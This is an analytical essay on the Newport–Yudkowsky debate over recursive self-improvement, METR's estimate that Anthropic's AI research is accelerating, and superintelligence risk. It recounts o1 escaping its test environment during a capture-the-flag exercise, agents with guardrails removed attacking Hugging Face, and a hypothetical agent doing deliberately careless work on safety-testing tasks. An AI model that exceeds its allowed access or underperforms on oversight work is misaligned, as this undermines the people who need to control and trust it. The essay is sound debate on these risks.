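In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Shumer thought this had begun, and that the companies had taught AI to program first in order to bring it about. Newport called this "grade A nonsense". He said coding agents save time on tedious work, such as connecting an app's buttons to the right functions, but do not produce better AI models. In his view, better models come from mathematical ideas, for instance about how to apply reinforcement learning to a language model, and the programming comes afterward.

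Newport returned to the subject in June, after Anthropic published its report *When AI builds itself*. One section of his podcast episode *Are We About to Lose Control of AI?* is titled "Faster software development doesn't equal smarter AI". Anthropic partly agrees. Its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argued in a July note that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

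Dotterrer had already given the best answer to Newport on this point in autumn 2025. Newport imagined a language model having to write its own successor unaided. Dotterrer replied that people can stay involved. If AI makes researchers more productive, they improve AI sooner, and the improved AI makes them more productive again. He thought this was already happening, but offered little evidence of the effect's size.

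Improvements usually become harder to find as AI gets better. A loop of this kind therefore keeps accelerating only if better AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. Newport's *IEEE Spectrum* essay of November 2026 gives three reasons to doubt that it will: data, scientific breakthroughs and computing power.

Patel and Han's results show why data matters so much, but the gains they measured came partly from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which AI can help with. The objection about breakthroughs was stronger before AI began to prove major theorems, although proving a conjecture someone else posed is not the same as inventing a new way to train a model.

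Computing power is a harder limit to overcome, because software cannot manufacture chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers improvements that help much only in very large training runs. In his invented example, a change to a network's design saves about 10% in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If real improvements work this way, some of the past progress that people credit to clever methods depended on growing supplies of chips, and AI that improved only the software could not repeat it. Davidson agrees that this counts against a runaway loop, but guesses that the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress. He asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

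### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed test of whether AI is speeding up AI research took place inside Anthropic, Newport's main target. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

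METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company had not released. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

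METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. These findings bear directly on Newport's objections, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

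The result surprised people who already took the idea seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR, in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

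Nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025, so each company sped up once. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

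This explanation casts more doubt on the 80% figure, which METR offered only as a guess, than on the twofold one. If it is correct, Newport was closer to right about recursive self-improvement than about the plateau, since reinforcement learning is the tuning he expected to bring only modest gains. If Anthropic has had a single delayed boost, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate. If AI is instead doing more and more of the research, they should rise even faster in 2027, unless further improvements become harder to find quickly enough to offset the extra help.

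## Can AI be dangerous if today's systems have no goals?

Fast AI progress is more worrying if people can't control what it produces, and Yudkowsky is sure they won't be able to. Newport spent much of *The Case Against Superintelligence*, his autumn 2025 podcast episode, trying to show that Yudkowsky's reasoning goes wrong from the start. Yudkowsky begins with today's fairly simple systems, which companies already can't control reliably. ChatGPT, for example, discussed suicide with a teenager in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. He argues that a far more capable system would be no easier to control and would pursue whatever it most wanted, which is unlikely to be human happiness. In his view, it could harm people without hating them, just as builders can destroy an ant heap to put up a skyscraper without hating ants.

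Newport agrees that companies can't make a chatbot behave perfectly, but he thinks "control" is the wrong word for the problem. Nobody knows how the language model inside an agent arrives at each token. Companies adjust its behaviour with perhaps a few hundred thousand examples of good and bad answers, which works well for requests that resemble the examples and less well for others. He calls the resulting agents "simply unpredictable", but sees no intentions or plans in them. He compares a powerful agent to a golden retriever with a weedwhacker strapped to its back, which may well destroy the television without meaning to.

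### The hacking contest and the chess engine

Both men discuss a test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in a security exercise called capture the flag, which the player wins by obtaining the contents of a protected file. In one case the server that held the file wasn't running because of a mistake in the test setup. The agent using o1 got outside the area its testers had meant it to stay in and restarted the server in a way that handed over the file directly. Yudkowsky emphasised that no programmer had chosen this behaviour.

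Newport relied on a Reddit discussion in which engineers had looked into the case. Many online articles describe this workaround for a server that is down, so he thinks o1 was probably continuing the text much as those articles do. He complains that Yudkowsky talks as if o1 had an alien wish to free itself. That is unfair, at least to the clips Newport played, in which Yudkowsky describes a system that kept going after the file, the goal people had given it, and left its enclosure along the way.

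Dotterrer argues that the case defeats Newport's own point, because OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of shortcut and failed, which is what losing control means. But Dotterrer only assumes that OpenAI had tried. He writes that its engineers "no doubt" went to great lengths, without citing anything they did. The exercise also asked the agent to break into something, so the case is weak evidence of disobedience. Newport's theory about where o1 learned the trick doesn't help his argument much either, since o1 still used it.

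Dotterrer's better argument comes from Yudkowsky. When Klein asked what it means for an AI to want something, Yudkowsky said he preferred to ask how powerfully a system "steers reality", and gave a chess engine as his example. Whether or not the engine wants to win, it keeps moving the position towards its own victory, whatever its opponent does. Dotterrer concludes that a system that can steer events needs no inner life to depart from its makers' goals in dangerous ways.

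A strong chess engine is also unpredictable, but in a different way from Newport's dog. A spectator can't predict the engine's next move without playing as well as it does, but can safely predict that it will beat an amateur. With the dog, nobody can predict the outcome either, because the dog isn't aiming at one. If AI agents fail like the dog, people can limit what the agents have access to and expect most accidents to be small, but agents that fail like the engine would find ways around those limits.

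Dotterrer's argument also requires agents that can steer events in the wider world, since a chess engine steers only its game and endangers nobody. In autumn 2025 he said only that agents already did this "or they will soon".

### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

Newport also considers the whole discussion premature. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines someone lecturing a bioethics conference for an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone one. On the podcast he called this the "philosopher's fallacy", the mistake of working out the consequences of an assumption in such detail that you forget it was an assumption. He thinks the rationalists, a loose community that includes Yudkowsky and tries to reason more rigorously about large risks, made this mistake. In his account, they moved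 after ChatGPT from asking what would happen *if* somebody built superintelligence to asking what would happen *when* somebody did.

This history doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who was already predicting superintelligence in 2003. He may have been wrong, but ChatGPT didn't convert him.

Newport answered Yudkowsky's "Johnny-come-lately" remark by listing his qualifications and saying he would stay in the debate. Steven, a safety researcher who commented under Newport's post, took the remark to be about newcomers who assume that if language models can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. Steven's reading fits the rest of Yudkowsky's answer much better than Newport's does. Newport still had reason to be dissatisfied, because Yudkowsky told Klein how long he had held his belief but not why anyone should share it.

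Steven challenged Newport to say what he believes. If Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, Steven would reply that the human brain does things far beyond any language model, using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, not magic. He thinks running those algorithms on chips would allow such large gains in speed and scale that the result would be superintelligence, even without recursive self-improvement.

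Newport might instead accept that superintelligence is possible but be almost certain that it is more than twenty years away. Steven considers this far too confident, because twenty years is enough time for several new approaches to emerge, as comparing AI in 2005 and 2025 shows. He names François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, well-known researchers who doubt that language models are enough but still guess that superintelligence is plausible or even likely within twenty years.

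Or Newport might think either outcome is possible. In that case, Steven can't understand why Newport finds the discussion so strange, since people plan retirement and infrastructure twenty years ahead and worry about the climate in 2100.

Steven then turned the dinosaur analogy around, arguing that people should certainly be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years instead of five, and some of the field's founders feared it would end in human extinction. Neither writer cites a survey of what experts believe, and Newport's claim that most computer scientists think self-improving AI is nonsense is no better supported than Steven's suggestion that experts nearly agree. But Newport's analogy fails in one respect whatever the experts believe. He said on the podcast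 that nobody is trying to clone dinosaurs. People are trying to build superintelligence, and by September 2026 Newport himself was complaining that OpenAI and Anthropic were obsessed with it.

When another commenter asked for proof that superintelligence was coming, Steven replied that people move a space heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. He put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 50%, but thought reasonable people could say 20% or 80%. He considered being 95% sure that it would take longer well outside the reasonable range.

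A later commenter doubted that such estimates mean much. To the commenter, experts who reject language models but still give superintelligence even odds seemed to be relying on "vibes". People in the 2010s had expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by the 2020s, the commenter noted, and fusion power is always predicted to be fifteen years away. The commenter also argued that engineers can't necessarily copy the brain just because it is a physical object, since the same reasoning implies that mind reading should be possible, and nobody is close to it.

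These are good reasons to distrust the number 50, and also to lower it, since every failed forecast was too optimistic. They are weaker objections to a twenty-year horizon. Self-driving cars arrived late, but Newport's post of 10 September 2026 lists them among the most impressive AI systems. The doubtful commenter also thought that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction and wanted a worldwide ban on building it. This went further than Steven, who had only asked people to discuss the subject and plan for it.

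### "Doom trolling" and the reasons for carrying on

By June 2026 Newport was less concerned with Yudkowsky than with companies that issue similar warnings about their own products. His *Dear AI Companies* compares Anthropic's report on self-improving AI to an imaginary announcement by Ford that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison supports his earlier argument that such companies should stop work if they believe their warnings and stop issuing them if they don't.

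Anthropic's stated reason for continuing falls outside this dilemma, and Newport reports it fairly in the passages that Observational Epidemiology reprints. Anthropic would favour slowing down if that were possible, but sees no choice but to keep going while the least cautious developers advance at full speed. A company can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that its own withdrawal would leave the danger as great as before, or greater. If Ford stops making the trucks, nobody will burn in one, but if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI could still build an uncontrollable AI that would be just as dangerous to everyone.

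Newport answered this in an interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). He said that no accepted principle of consumer safety allows a company to release a harmful product because another country is releasing one too, and that solving geopolitical problems isn't the job of individual companies. This is plainly right for trucks or dog food, but less clearly so when the whole question is whether stopping would prevent the harm.

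But Anthropic's reason is also convenient, because every company in a race can say the same about the others. It justifies carrying on only if Anthropic's presence reduces the danger by more than its work adds to it by speeding up the race. Some of the best evidence against this is an admission by Anthropic's own Hubinger, quoted by Newport, that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and isn't clearly on track to have one. Newport had also demanded that worried companies lobby to make their rivals stop. Anthropic's reason doesn't weaken that demand, because a company that can't usefully stop alone has good reason to want a rule that stops everybody.

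A reader of Newport's blog gave the best direct reply to the other half of the dilemma, pointing out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and worked hard to hide it. Another reader objected that the comparison was far-fetched, since AI companies advertise the danger. But that difference makes the comparison useful, because the public would have been better off if the oil companies had issued alarming reports, even while they went on selling oil. A company that doesn't intend to stop could easily satisfy Newport by keeping quiet.

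Newport suspected several motives for insincere warnings, including recruiting engineers, impressing investors and attracting regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford. He told Amanpour and Company that the companies' predictions of mass white-collar unemployment had faded around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares, and that warnings about self-improving AI then replaced them. The timing is suspicious, but in the same interview he said the main explanation was probably cultural, because people in Silicon Valley find it normal to talk about machines replacing humanity. By September, Newport was writing that the more he spoke to sources connected to the companies, the more he thought their beliefs drove their irresponsible behaviour. If so, their warnings are sincere, and the question is again whether people who believe such things should stop.

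In a September 2026 op-ed, Newport used their sincerity against them in another way. He wrote that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, haven't necessarily seen frightening new evidence when they sound grave about AI, because rationalists always talk like this. In *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, Zappable replied to Newport by name, objecting that he dismisses catastrophic risk and implies that readers can ignore the people warning of it because they are weird. The objection is fair, because although Newport has a reason not to treat each new warning as news, long-standing warnings could still be right.

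### Which agents, and how dangerous?

Hubinger was responding to the resignation on 8 September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Newport responded the next day by tracing the danger to one narrow kind of agent. This kind of agent has hacking tools and consults an LLM whose guardrails its developers have removed. It carries out the LLM's suggestions with few checks or none, runs unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days, and is built to prompt the LLM for another step whenever one fails. Newport's earlier comparison was to a dog with a weedwhacker, but he now compared the danger to a pack of horses with Gatling guns loose in Times Square. He said the companies could stop building such agents immediately with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

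Unlike the dog and the scarier horses, Newport's persistent agent is pursuing a stated goal. It compares its situation with that goal and keeps looking for new steps until something works. This is steering in Yudkowsky's sense, though Newport never attributes desires to the system. He doesn't mention Dotterrer, but he reaches Dotterrer's main point, that an agent can be dangerous without wanting anything.

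Newport hadn't changed his mind about extinction. He wrote that LLM-powered agents can't become superintelligent on their own because the abilities of LLMs are too uneven, and in a post the next day he predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". That post also came close to answering Steven. Newport wrote that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and that if it is, it lies "many, many key technical innovations" away. So he doesn't think it is impossible, although his title calls it a fairy tale and Welborn shared his November essay under a headline saying that it won't happen. He also doesn't claim to be sure that it is more than twenty years off, since he gives no date for the missing innovations. The remaining answer is that it may or may not come, with no estimate of the odds, and to that answer Steven replied that people should plan.

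Newport now wants outsiders to step in. He considers the companies "far too weird" to reform themselves and called Gary Marcus's proposed boycott of their consumer products a good start. Yudkowsky had asked for much more a year earlier. He wanted AI chips gathered in a few data centres under international supervision, so that governments could switch everything off if they were lucky enough to get a warning. Newport would stop only the reckless experiments and allow other AI research. The two may be hard to separate, because long runs with little supervision are also a selling point of ordinary coding agents. Shumer had boasted in February of leaving one alone for four hours.

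Helen Toner challenged a different part of Newport's position at their Georgetown panel on 9 November. She suggested that many agents working together could amount to a form of superintelligence, in which case the limits of a single agent are only modestly reassuring. Companies and armies do things that none of their members could do alone, and no single mind runs them. Newport's alternative is a collection of AIs with one task each, which lets people inspect every part and restrict its job. They would lose much of that advantage if the parts began to assign work to one another. According to 林, Newport urged people in an *IEEE Spectrum* essay ten days after the panel to examine what agents can do, how their developers have built them, and whether anyone can understand and control them as they run, which is largely consistent with Dotterrer's views.

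The essay also cites CRUX, a project that gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. 林 describes a follow-up in October in which each agent had seven days and $10,000 worth of access to a model. The agents designed better experiments than before, but the researchers who had posed the questions would still have rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents also had trouble abandoning directions that weren't working. The sample was tiny and the judges knew that AI had produced the work. The result still supports Newport about present limits, because the agents were not steering very well when they persisted in the wrong direction.

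### Random or systematic failure?

Newport is confident in ordinary coding agents partly because OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of their work and found no high-severity incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face over the summer were the other, persistent kind, and Newport says OpenAI released them because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking test. They had hacking tools and a hacking goal, so their attack on a company's computers was not random damage and is closer to the chess engine than to the dog.

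Ordinary coding agents could also fail systematically without doing anything such a scan would flag as serious. Suppose an agent worked carefully on most tasks but carelessly whenever the task was to test another AI system's safeguards. Each lapse would look like an ordinary mistake. To find the pattern, someone would have to give the agent matched tasks of both kinds and compare the results.

Newport could explain such a pattern without goals. The examples that push a model towards some answers and away from others might also unintentionally push it towards poor work on one subject. But his word guesser would then fail systematically, and he had introduced it to show that failures are merely unpredictable.

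A company that relied on a careless agent for safety research could end up trusting safeguards that don't work, whether or not the agent had goals. This would be very different from Yudkowsky's scenario, because the agent would not be seeking power.
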